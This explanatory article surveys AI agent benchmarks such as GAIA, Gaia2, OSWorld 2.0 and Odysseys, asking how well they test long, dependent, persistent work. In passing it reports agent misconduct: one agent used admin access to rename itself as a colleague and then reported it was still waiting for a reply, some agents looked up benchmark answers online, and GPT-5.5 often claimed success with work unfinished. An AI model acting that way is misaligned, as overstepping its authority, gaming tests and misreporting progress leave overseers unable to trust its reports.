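# How far AI agent benchmarks test sustained multi-step work

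## What makes an agent's work sequential?

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well agents do this. The tasks may be questions that take a lot of searching to answer, errands in simulated shops and offices, or faults in real software. Most benchmarks use bounded tasks, which have a fixed start, a fixed goal and a point at which a grader scores the result. Much of the work that people give agents instead consists of connected jobs. For example, a programmer who uses a coding assistant for a week gives it one job after another in the same code, and Friday's job can go wrong because of something the assistant did on Tuesday. How well a benchmark score predicts performance on such work depends on how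 much of the sequence the benchmark reproduces.

### How a benchmark runs an agent

A model uses browsers and files only through a harness, also called a scaffold, which supplies the tools, carries out the actions the model proposes and manages its memory. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out to developers who build their own tests.

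A run starts with an instruction, say to book a certain flight. The model picks an action, the harness executes it, and the result goes back to the model as an observation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing an action $a_t$ from that history. The environment $E$ returns the observation $o_t$, and $f$ adds the action and the observation to the history. Each step is one action, and the starting history $h_0$ contains only the instruction.

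The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early collection of eight interactive environments, set a maximum number of turns and recorded "Task Limit Exceeded" for an agent that used them up or began to repeat itself.

Then a grader scores the run, usually by end-state grading, which checks only the final answer, files or database. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say "Your flight has been booked", but the run succeeds only if the database contains a reservation. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the route it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. The drawback is that the score doesn't show how the agent reached the result.

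The last step is a reset, which returns the conversation, files and environment to a clean state before the next task. Anthropic gives two reasons for isolating attempts like this. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together through no fault of the agent. Leftover data can also give the agent an unfair advantage, as it did in some internal tests when Claude, Anthropic's own model, read the version history of earlier attempts. The reset is sound practice for measuring performance on one task, but it also discards whatever the agent would have carried into the next.

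### Steps inside a task and tasks inside a session

An agent's work can be sequential at two levels. Each action within a task depends on earlier observations, and each task within a working session builds on earlier tasks in the same conversation and files. A benchmark task may take fifty steps without building on any earlier task.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long-running agents, distinguishes episodes from sessions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. A session is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent, and it may contain many episodes or none. An episode can also span several sessions if the system saves its state in between. The survey attributes some of the confusion in research on agent memory to mixing up the two terms, since "long-term" sometimes means beyond one episode and sometimes beyond one session.

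In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into two ways of running the same tasks. In independent evaluation, each task gets a fresh session, with no earlier conversation and no files in the agent's home folder. In sequential evaluation, the tasks share one session, which starts clean only before the first task. In the loop above, the second task's $h_0$ then contains the new instruction plus the history from the first task.

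Most benchmarks set tasks that take several steps but run each task independently, carrying no state from one to the next. Froger and colleagues place three of the best-known benchmarks in this group: GAIA (questions for a general assistant), τ-bench (simulated customer service) and SWE-bench (repairs to open-source software). Some newer benchmarks keep state between tasks. Coding assistants and personal agents in daily use routinely keep it too, solving one task after another as history, files and memory accumulate.

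### Length and dependence

The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to whether the work is sequential. The research organisation METR estimates the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would be a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. The same goes for looking for needles in a haystack of ten million words. In both cases, one could split the work among many people, or many copies of a model, all working at the same time.

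METR gives debugging a complex system as an example of a task that really is long, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Nobody can start on the fifth problem while a colleague works on the first, because the fifth is not visible yet and part of its explanation may lie in the first four fixes. The maths problems lack this dependence, in which a later step can succeed only if an earlier result was right and the agent kept it and used it correctly.

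Researchers can measure length and dependence separately. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, built a benchmark of 233 desktop tasks and a system in which a planning model divides each task among up to five workers at separate desktops. They counted the workers' total steps and the critical path, which counts steps taken side by side only once and limits how soon the work can finish. The 164 tasks with independent parts took 74 steps on average, with a critical path of 34. The 19 serial tasks took fewer steps, 43 on average, but had a longer critical path of 40. The other 50 tasks were partly dependent. The mix of task types is weak evidence about desktop work in general, because Yu and colleagues chose tasks that suit parallel work. The critical path also depends on how well the planner found the places to split each task.

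Splitting work among several agents can lower performance when the work does not divide easily. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents, holding tools, prompts and computing budget equal. On a benchmark of financial analysis, which divides well, the best kind of team improved on the single agent's score by 80.8%. On a planning benchmark set in a game, where the agent must satisfy constraints in order, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. These results support METR's point, but dependence between steps may not explain the whole difference, because the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to lower performance wherever a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

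Some researchers count independent pieces of work towards a task's length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of actions an optimal agent would need. They count eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. By this definition, a simple task is still short even if an agent spends fifty actions failing at it. They lengthen tasks in two ways. *Depth* inserts steps that even an optimal agent cannot skip. *Breadth* joins independent tasks into one workflow, whose horizon is the sum of their horizons plus an overhead for switching and checking.

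By METR's reasoning, adding independent tasks does not make work more sequential, but it does create overhead when one agent does them all. A thousand maths problems divide perfectly among a thousand workers, but an agent given all of them in one conversation must at least keep track of which ones it has done. Tasks that would be independent if kept apart can also affect each other. In one example from Wang, Bai and colleagues, a robot must make sure it did not knock over a cylinder during an earlier job of stacking cubes.

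### A definition without a step count

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as long-horizon, regardless of step count, if the result "materially depends" on whether the agent keeps track of state, respects the dependences between steps or recovers from errors over many interactions. Its main example is a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

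The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and these two actions decided the outcome. The run would rank among the longer ones by step count, but most of those steps were spent waiting. Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty.

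The definition is vague because "materially" sets no threshold, so two careful readers could disagree about a given task. Chen and colleagues define horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions that a task requires. Their definition is easier to apply, but unless "sequential" is read strictly, it ranks the thousand maths problems among the longest-horizon tasks. The vaguer definition is more useful for judging whether a benchmark tests sustained work, because it specifies what can go wrong.

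### Five questions to put to a benchmark

1. How many steps does a task take?
2. Do later steps depend on earlier ones?
3. Does state persist after the task?
4. Does the goal or the environment change during the work?
5. When does the work end, and what does the grader score?

Two invented tasks of equal length show how much the answers can differ. In the *invoice task*, a folder holds six scanned invoices, and the agent must rename each file after the invoice number printed on it. For each invoice, the agent opens the scan in one step and renames the file in another. In the *script task*, a program meant to produce a monthly sales report contains six faults, each of which stops the program before it reaches the next. For each fault, the agent runs the program in one step to see the fault and edits the code in another to remove it.

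Both tasks take twelve steps if the agent makes no mistakes. Real runs will take more, and an agent that misreads the error messages might take forty steps on the script. The average number of steps in real runs therefore reflects both the size of the task and the agent's difficulty with it.

An agent's work is sequential when later steps depend on earlier ones. In the invoice task, the longest chain of dependent steps is two. Six agents could finish the task in the time of two steps, and a mistake on one invoice leaves the other five correct. Increasing the number of invoices to a thousand wouldn't lengthen the chain. In the script task, all twelve steps form one chain. Suppose the second fix converts the sales dates from text into a proper date format, and the fourth fault is a line further down that only works with text. An agent that remembers its second fix will correct that line. If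 that fix has dropped out of its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), the agent may convert the dates back to text and reintroduce the second fault. Twelve steps are enough here to make the outcome depend on memory and recovery.

**Persistence** means that the results of a task remain after it ends. A benchmark that resets would delete both folders after grading, but in an office the script would run again next month. If the agent had hard-coded this month's file name to get the script working, the script would fail then, and the agent would start its next job with a fault it had caused. Even the invoice task can have later consequences, since a misnamed file causes trouble when somebody looks for it.

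**Change.** Neither task, as described, changes while the agent works. If a seventh invoice arrived partway through, the agent would have to check the folder again before finishing. If the sales department asked for a different report halfway through, some of the fixes might no longer be useful. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a case of this kind from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work. New budget and vendor constraints arrive through a team chat, and the agent has to reconsider entries in a purchase-order form.

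A grader can compare the six file names with a list and give five sixths of the marks for five correct names. For the script, it would run the program and check the report. An agent that fixed five of the six faults would still have produced no report, so end-state grading would give it the same score as an agent that did nothing. End-state grading can also miss damage. If the agent in the simulated company had reached the right colleague and started the server, a check on the server alone would have passed the run even though the account was still under the wrong name. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish task completion, which depends only on the final state, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent had authority for every action it took.

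Both invented tasks end when the agent delivers its result, but much real work continues after that, and Xu and colleagues separate this from the length of a run. A long run may end the agent's responsibility as soon as it submits its result, whereas a duty to keep a service within its operating limits may need only a short run each week but last for a quarter. If the agent had to keep the sales report working all year, each repair might take two steps, and the number of steps would indicate almost nothing about how long the agent was responsible for the report.

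## How much sequential work do general assistant questions require?

General assistant benchmarks test agents on tasks that people would give a capable secretary, such as finding a fact, adding up a spreadsheet or arranging a meeting. The best known, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), has 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. Each has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. The agent receives the question, sometimes with a file such as a photograph, and a program compares its answer with the stored one.

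### Steps and levels in GAIA

GAIA has three levels of difficulty, based on the steps and tools used by the people who wrote the questions. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of actions. A step is whatever the writer chose to note down, so it corresponds only loosely to an agent's action. The step limits aren't strict either, as the writer listed eight steps for a Level 1 question that asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne.

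The people who checked the questions took an average of 6.8 minutes per question at Level 1, 10.5 at Level 2 and 17.7 at Level 3. Agents only have to look things up. Mialon and colleagues required no action on a website beyond clicking, to avoid spamming real sites, so agents never have to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting.

### The astronaut question

One Level 3 question starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. The agent must find the NASA astronaut group to which the smaller one belonged. It must then name the member of that group who had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and give that time in minutes. A person might work it out like this:

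1. Find the picture. NASA titled it "Apollo 12: Self-Portrait".
2. Identify the smaller astronaut. The photograph shows Alan Bean on the Moon, with the photographer, Pete Conrad, reflected in his visor. The smaller figure is Conrad.
3. Find Conrad's group, which is the second, selected in 1962.
4. List its nine members.
5. Look up how long each spent in space, and drop Elliot See, who died before he could fly.
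6. Compare the other eight. Ed White has the lowest total, from a single flight of 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes.
7. Convert this to minutes, which gives 5,876.

The later steps of this question depend on the earlier ones. An agent that mistakes Bean for the smaller astronaut will go on to the third group and name the wrong person, even if it does everything else correctly. Only the lookups in step 5 are independent of each other, so nine workers could do them at once. If each lookup and each other step takes one action, the question takes fifteen actions, and the longest chain of dependent actions is seven.

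A question takes fewer steps for a model that already knows some of the intermediate facts. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 without web access could answer some questions that people had needed a browser to answer, mostly because it had memorised those facts.

The agent doesn't change any files, messages or bookings when it answers a question, so a mistake about Conrad has no effect on the next question, which may be about the butterfat in a pint of ice cream.

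### What a single correct answer shows and hides

GAIA's grader evens out differences in format, then requires a near-exact match with the reference answer. Even the astronaut question needs this tolerance, because it asks for a comma as the thousands separator but the answer printed in the paper is "White; 5876". This grading is objective, takes little effort and needs no human or AI judge, but preparing the questions takes more work. Two more people answered each new question independently, and only 68% of the questions were good enough to keep unchanged. Writing and checking one question took about two hours.

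GAIA's format excludes work that has no single right answer, such as planning a holiday or drafting a difficult letter. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that real users ask vaguer questions, and that a useful assistant would then cite its sources. GAIA grades only the final answer, not the sources or steps used to reach it.

An agent could in principle get full marks on GAIA's public validation questions by finding the answers online, as *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) warns. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs of agents on four other benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. A grader that checks only the final answer would not detect either problem.

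### GAIA scores, then and now

In November 2023, GPT-4 with plugins that the researchers picked by hand answered about 15% of the questions, and none at Level 3. People answered 92%. The *GAIA Leaderboard* now has a top score of 93.36% on the questions with private answers, from a system that combines several models and dates from June 2026. This system is at least level with the human checkers at every level of difficulty:

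| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Top system, June 2026 | 97.85% | 91.82% | 87.76% |
| Human checkers | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

General-purpose agents have scored lower. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) gives 74.6% for the strongest one on *HAL*, Kapoor and colleagues' Princeton University leaderboard, which uses the public questions. That figure probably understates what current models can do, because *HAL* has paused adding new models.

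The top score is good evidence that an agent can work through half a dozen dependent findings to reach an exact answer, but no evidence that it can send, book or edit something and then deal with the consequences.

### Gaia2 adds state and events

In a simulation, an agent can change things without affecting real people. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with twelve applications, including email, calendar, contacts and cabs. Each simulated phone holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) of an invented user's data. Of the benchmark's 1,120 scenarios, 800 are original and 320 are variants that add disturbances such as failing tools or put other agents in charge of the applications.

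The phone's clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and events arrive whether or not it acts. In one scenario, the agent must message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, when the benchmark launched, but it scored zero on these timed scenarios. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting its thinking time, it scored 34.4% on them, so it could do some of the tasks but was too slow.

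The grader checks every action that changes the phone against a reference solution and ignores how much the agent reads. Actions that depend on each other must be in the right order, but independent ones can be in any order. The number of actions must also match the reference, so an agent that orders the requested cab but also sends an unwanted message should fail. GAIA's grader would miss such side effects. The grader matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

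Scenarios vary a lot in how much each step depends on earlier ones. One asks the agent to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. This may take dozens of edits, but as in the invoice task, none depends on another. The cab scenario needs fewer actions, but what the agent should do next depends on who has replied.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) says that each Gaia2 scenario sets up its own application state and preserves changes within it. Those changes last only until the scenario ends, so a mistake such as ordering an unwanted cab does not affect the next scenario. Researchers have since run Gaia2 without these resets.

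### AgencyBench builds on earlier results

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups 138 tasks into 32 scenarios, most of them about building games and other software. The agent receives a scenario's one to five tasks in order, and the results of earlier tasks affect later ones. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku as a web page. The first task is to draw the board, and the second is to let two players take turns placing stones. The third adds a check for the winner, with undo and replay, the fourth lets players save and restore a game, and the fifth adds a diagnostics panel. By then, everything the first four tasks required must still work. If the agent stores the moves badly in the second task, it may have trouble with undo in the third and saving in the fourth.

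Li and colleagues report that AgencyBench scenarios average 90 tool calls and a million tokens. The average scenario contains 4.3 tasks, so each task takes about 21 tool calls, close to the 22.5 they list for Gaia2. AgencyBench is therefore longer mainly because each scenario joins several tasks together.

The measurements of individual models also suggest shorter runs than the headline figure. Seven of the nine models averaged 65 or fewer rounds of tool calls per scenario, although one round may contain several calls. The models' average time per scenario ranged from 18 minutes to 1.4 hours.

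If the agent's work earns less than 60% of the marks for a task, a simulated user explains which criteria it missed, and the agent tries again. GPT-5.2 had the best average score, 56.5%, and its pass rate rose from 28.1% with up to one round of feedback to 53.1% with up to two. This feedback makes an early failure less likely to ruin later tasks, but an agent that reaches 60% moves on to the next task with its remaining faults uncorrected.

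### ShellBench starts from a messy workspace

The 100 tasks in *ShellBench* are separate, but each begins in a folder that looks as if somebody has used it for years. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) based the tasks on patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. A language model grades 90 of the tasks, and code tests grade the other ten. The model-graded tasks have a median of 188 files each, including emails, receipts and chat logs, some of them out of date or malicious. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion, and more than half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

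In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one place as open, but an email shows that it has a private party that evening. The agent must also name the files that establish the budget and the timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, so a grader like GAIA's would have passed 98% of them. Only 220, or 26%, met every criterion, and 518 failed solely because they left out a source. A missing source makes the choice harder for a user to check, but the group could still eat at the restaurant.

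Safety failures are harder to excuse. Across all tasks, 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion failed a safety criterion.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 62.5%, across five harnesses and three reasoning-effort settings. It passed all three attempts in 48.8% of cases (pass^3) and at least one in 75.1%. Some of the failures are probably the judge's mistakes. When Koc and colleagues had people regrade a sample of individual criteria, the human graders confirmed 186 of the judge's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

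### Where each benchmark resets

The five questions about steps, dependence, persistence, change and grading have different answers for the four benchmarks:

| | GAIA | Gaia2 | AgencyBench | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the work | About 5 to 10 human steps, more at Level 3 | About 22 tool calls, with a limit of 200 steps | About 90 tool calls per scenario | A short request and a median of 188 files |
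| Dependence | Within a question | Within a scenario, to varying degrees | Within and between tasks | Within a task |
| Persistence | None | Until the scenario ends | Across up to five tasks | Until the task ends |
| Change during the work | None by design | New events and a running clock | New requirements and feedback | None; the conflicts are in the files from the start |
| What the grader scores | The final answer | Every action that changes the phone | Each task's output | Every criterion, all or nothing |

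GAIA, Gaia2 and ShellBench reset after every task, and AgencyBench resets after every scenario. The usual way of packaging benchmarks encourages these resets. ShellBench uses the Harbor format, which bundles each task with its own files and grader, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how GAIA and Gaia2 fit the same format.

The full inboxes of Gaia2 and the cluttered folders of ShellBench test whether an agent can make sense of accumulated state, but the benchmarks' designers created that state. An agent that misfiles a receipt in ShellBench never has to look for it later. Of the four benchmarks, only AgencyBench requires an agent to continue from its own finished work.

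## How long and how dependent are tasks in interactive environments?

In an interactive environment, such as a working website or a desktop computer, an agent's actions affect what it sees next and sometimes what it can still do, whereas answering a GAIA question changes nothing outside the agent. Tasks in interactive environments have grown from a few dozen turns at most in 2023 to several hundred tool calls in 2026.

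### AgentBench's eight environments

Liu and colleagues estimated how many turns a problem takes in each of AgentBench's eight environments. A turn is roughly one step: one message from the agent and the environment's reply. The last column covers all the models they tested.

| Environment | Turns per problem | What the score measures | GPT-4's score | Runs that hit the task limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
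| Operating system | 8 | Problems solved | 42.4% | 23.9% |
| Database | 5 | Problems solved | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 15 | Accuracy of the answer | 58.8% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 30 | Games won | 74.5% | 0% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 25 | Share of the story recovered | 16.6% | 82.5% |
| Household | 35 | Problems solved | 78.0% | 22.1% |
| Web shopping | 5 | Match with the requested product | 61.1% | 27.8% |
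| Web browsing | 10 | Single steps correct | 29.0% | 35.0% |

The household problems are the longest. The agent moves around a text-based simulated home and does chores such as putting a pan on the dining table. GPT-4 solved 78% of the household problems but only 32% of the five-turn database problems. Across all models, 53% of the database runs ended because the agent broke a strict format rule, a failure unrelated to task length.

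"Task Limit Exceeded" was the most common reason for an unfinished run. Liu and colleagues took it as a sign of weak reasoning and decision-making over many turns, but an agent can also run out of turns while it is still making progress. In the puzzles, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to reconstruct a strange story, and its score is the share it has recovered when the rounds run out, so reaching the limit is a normal way to finish. The harness may also have caused some of these unfinished runs, because it kept only about 3,500 tokens of conversation and dropped the oldest turns. An agent searching a house for a pan could lose its record of the rooms it had already tried.

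Web browsing is nominally ten turns long, but Liu and colleagues scored each step separately. They adapted the task from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded human sessions on real websites. At each step, the agent sees a moment from the recording and picks the next action. The next step continues from the recording whatever the agent picks, so a wrong click at step two can't take it to the wrong page at step three. An agent could therefore get 29% of the steps right without completing any task.

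### Thirty steps and a reset

Three later benchmarks grade whole tasks. WebArena (2023) runs working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. In one task, the agent must plan an efficient drive around Pittsburgh's art museums and save the order of visits in a code repository. To do this, it looks up the museums, finds them on a map, works out a route and edits a file. A program then checks the file. Agents usually get at most 30 steps. Researchers host the sites themselves, so they can reset each site to the same starting state.

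The first OSWorld (2024) has 369 tasks on a real desktop, which the agent sees through screenshots and controls with a mouse and keyboard. One task is to read pictures of recent receipts and enter them in a bookkeeping spreadsheet. This resembles the invoice task because no receipt depends on another. A script checks the finished spreadsheet, and the virtual computer returns to a saved snapshot before the next task. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and agents average about 30 steps. Phone tasks can be about as long. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives an average of 27.8 steps for MobileWorld, whose 201 tasks emphasise longer work.

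In τ-bench (2024), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer and reveals details during the conversation. To exchange two items from the same order, for example, the agent must confirm who the customer is, find the order, look up the replacements and make the exchange. The shop's rules allow only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges the first item before asking about others can no longer exchange the second. At the end, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. The database is then reset for the next customer. τ-bench also introduced the pass^k measure, which ShellBench uses with three attempts.

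These benchmarks test several abilities that long work requires. The agent sees one page, screen or record at a time and must navigate to find the rest. If it opens the wrong menu, it can notice and go back without penalty, because only the end state is graded. In some tasks, such as the two exchanges, later steps also depend on earlier ones. But the agent has to keep track of its work for only about 30 steps, and it never has to rely on its own faulty work from the day before, such as a spreadsheet it filled in wrongly.

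### OSWorld 2.0

By the middle of 2026, agents had nearly solved the first OSWorld. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the corrected edition of the original benchmark, and the top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) was 90.2% in August.

The new version has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as before. The times come from ranges, such as "2–5 hours", given by two annotators for each task. A small trained team created about 90% of the tasks after learning the professional software from tutorials and manuals. Only a few tasks came from interviews with practitioners.

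Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it could make only one call per step. When the harness allowed several calls per step, the same model averaged 597 calls in 161 steps on the same tasks, nearly twice as many calls in about half as many steps. The increase from 30 to 318 is too large to be an effect of the harness alone, but smaller differences between benchmarks could be.

One task, an expense claim for a conference trip, shows what the extra steps contain. In a run of 493 steps, the agent:

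- read the reimbursement policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense (step 9);
- opened receipts for flights, lodging and registration in an email inbox (from step 10);
- found the employee number in an old expense report, the only place it appeared (step 139);
- checked the amounts against bank records (step 249);
- wrote a script to assemble three supporting documents (step 274);
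- began filling in the new report (step 290) and submitted it (step 492).

Several workers could have collected the receipts and bank records at the same time, but the form depends on all of these documents. It also requires the account codes, which the agent had read some 280 steps earlier. The agent earned 76% of the marks. It made small errors in the daily allowances and left some images out of the attachments.

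Unlike the first version, OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit. Tasks average 27 checkpoints, which a grader checks against the final state. The stricter score counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. At launch, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with several calls per step, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%.

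Yuan and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how long they take people. The figures below show the share of tasks each model completed in full.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
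| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with a one-in-seven chance of completing each task would still fail all 17 about 7% of the time. The overall trend is more convincing, since GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks that take people less than 137 minutes but only one of the 38 longer ones.

Running out of steps was seldom the problem for GPT-5.5, which scored about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Yuan and colleagues had a language model label the runs and people verify the labels. A run could have more than one label. GPT-5.5 stopped or reported success while important work remained in 90 of its 108 runs. It ran short of steps or time in only one, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 26. No model they examined spent more than 7% of its effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

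The same labels flag a possible mismatch between the state of the task and what the environment or grader recorded in 46 of GPT-5.5's runs, which suggests that the agent was not always at fault.

Ten of the tasks change while the agent works. In the purchase-order task, where new budget and vendor rules arrive by team chat, GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet. Opus 4.7 left that row alone but missed a late approval for one item.

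Some damage agents cause matters only to the computer's next user. In an audio-mixing task, an agent saw that about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of files anyway and eventually filled the disk. A separate safety check covers this kind of damage. But every task starts from its own prepared workspace, so no agent had to work on a disk it had filled in an earlier task.

Newer models score much higher, though under different conditions. Steel's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.9% on an August release of the benchmark. Steel notes that this run used modified tasks and grading. An agent from the company Simular had a similar partial score, 73.0%, but completed only 28.25% of tasks. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.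 According to Steel, the Astra figure is a partial score on an offline subset of the tasks. It is therefore not comparable with the 20.6% from launch, which counts only completed tasks.

### Odysseys

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh et al., 2026) contains 200 long web tasks built from people's browsing histories. The researchers recruited 248 people to label 2,380 of their own browsing sessions, then kept the 696 that were clear and feasible. Most of these were short and involved a single site, so the long tasks are not recordings of long sessions. GPT-5.4 joined related sessions into 90 of the tasks and expanded single sessions into another 80, which people then reviewed. The researchers wrote the other 30.

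Agents work on the live internet, starting from Google. The tasks mostly involve searching and comparing and exclude actions such as completing a purchase, partly because the websites are real. No one can restore the live internet to a saved state, but the agents have little opportunity to change it.

Jang and colleagues found that a language model's single pass-or-fail verdict on a whole run was unreliable. To reach that verdict, the model had to look through up to a hundred screenshots and decide whether the agent had done everything in its instructions, which averaged 272 words per task. They split each task into an average of 6.1 requirements, called rubrics, and had the model judge them one at a time. One rubric might require that a spreadsheet of knee surgeons contain exactly ten names.

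On 120 runs, the single verdict matched human labels 75% of the time. When a run passed only if it met every rubric, agreement rose to 93%. The human graders worked rubric by rubric, which probably favoured the rubric method. Rubrics also allow partial credit. The headline score is still pass/fail, since a run must meet every rubric, but it rests on several small judgements.

With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 44.5%. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. When Jang and colleagues reran it with a limit of 200 steps, its score rose to 76.5%. Many of its failures at 100 steps were therefore unfinished work. It often spent too long on research and hadn't started the document it was supposed to produce. The extra steps didn't help the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, which had completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and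 no more by step 200.

How much the steps of a task depend on each other varies widely in Odysseys. When GPT-5.4 joined sessions together, it was told to make at least 30% of the steps depend on an earlier result, so the rest could be independent. In one easy task, the agent must find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, check whether a cooking pot comes in light green, and find a video about dishwasher installation. It could do these in any order. In one hard task, it must plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each. The route connects the parts, but the agent could look up the 30 schedules mostly in parallel. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both got stuck at that stage and scored zero on all tasks of this kind. Jang and colleagues suggest that teams of agents would help, which is plausible because so much of the work can be divided.

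### Why do scores fall on longer tasks?

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the first version of OSWorld and 20.6% on the second. Tasks in the second version are longer, but their steps also depend more on one another and are individually harder, and the grading is stricter. Any of these differences could lower the score.

Odysseys provides the best evidence about length because Jang and colleagues changed the step limit while keeping the model and tasks the same. At 100 steps, the limit accounted for roughly 32 percentage points of Opus 4.6's failures. This shows that the tasks need many steps, but not that the agent gets worse as a run goes on. Opus 4.6 earned about as much credit per step with the higher limit as with the lower one, which suggests that it was still doing useful work after step 100.

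The decline in completion rates with human time in OSWorld 2.0 is harder to interpret. A three-hour task probably involves more specialised software and more checkpoints than a half-hour task, as well as more steps. Even in the shortest group, the completion rate was 24% at best, far below the scores on the first OSWorld. Tasks in that group still take much longer than two minutes, so length could explain part of this gap too.

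Some individual steps are clearly harder. In one booking task, an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. An agent that works from screenshots aims at the close button, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. The agent would fail just as easily if this were the task's only step. In another task, the agent must rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing, and misreading a dimension ruins the part. Yuan and colleagues found that four in nine of the tasks that people can finish within half an hour were hard for agents, which they attribute to demands on perception and timing. However, their percentages imply that there were only nine such tasks, so this is weak evidence.

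Yuan and colleagues emphasize hidden state more, which is close to dependence. Hidden state is information that the agent must find for itself and keep up to date, such as the employee number in the old expense report. They examined whether agents reached each kind of difficulty and failed because of it, and concluded that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state. The raw scores do not show this pattern. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of about 50% on tasks that require inferring hidden state and 52.5% on those that require tracking many items, but only 44% on tasks that require editing media or precise placement. Yuan and colleagues warn that raw scores can mislead because an agent may fail for an unrelated reason before it reaches the relevant difficulty. Their own method relies on judging why each run failed, which is difficult when a run has several faults.

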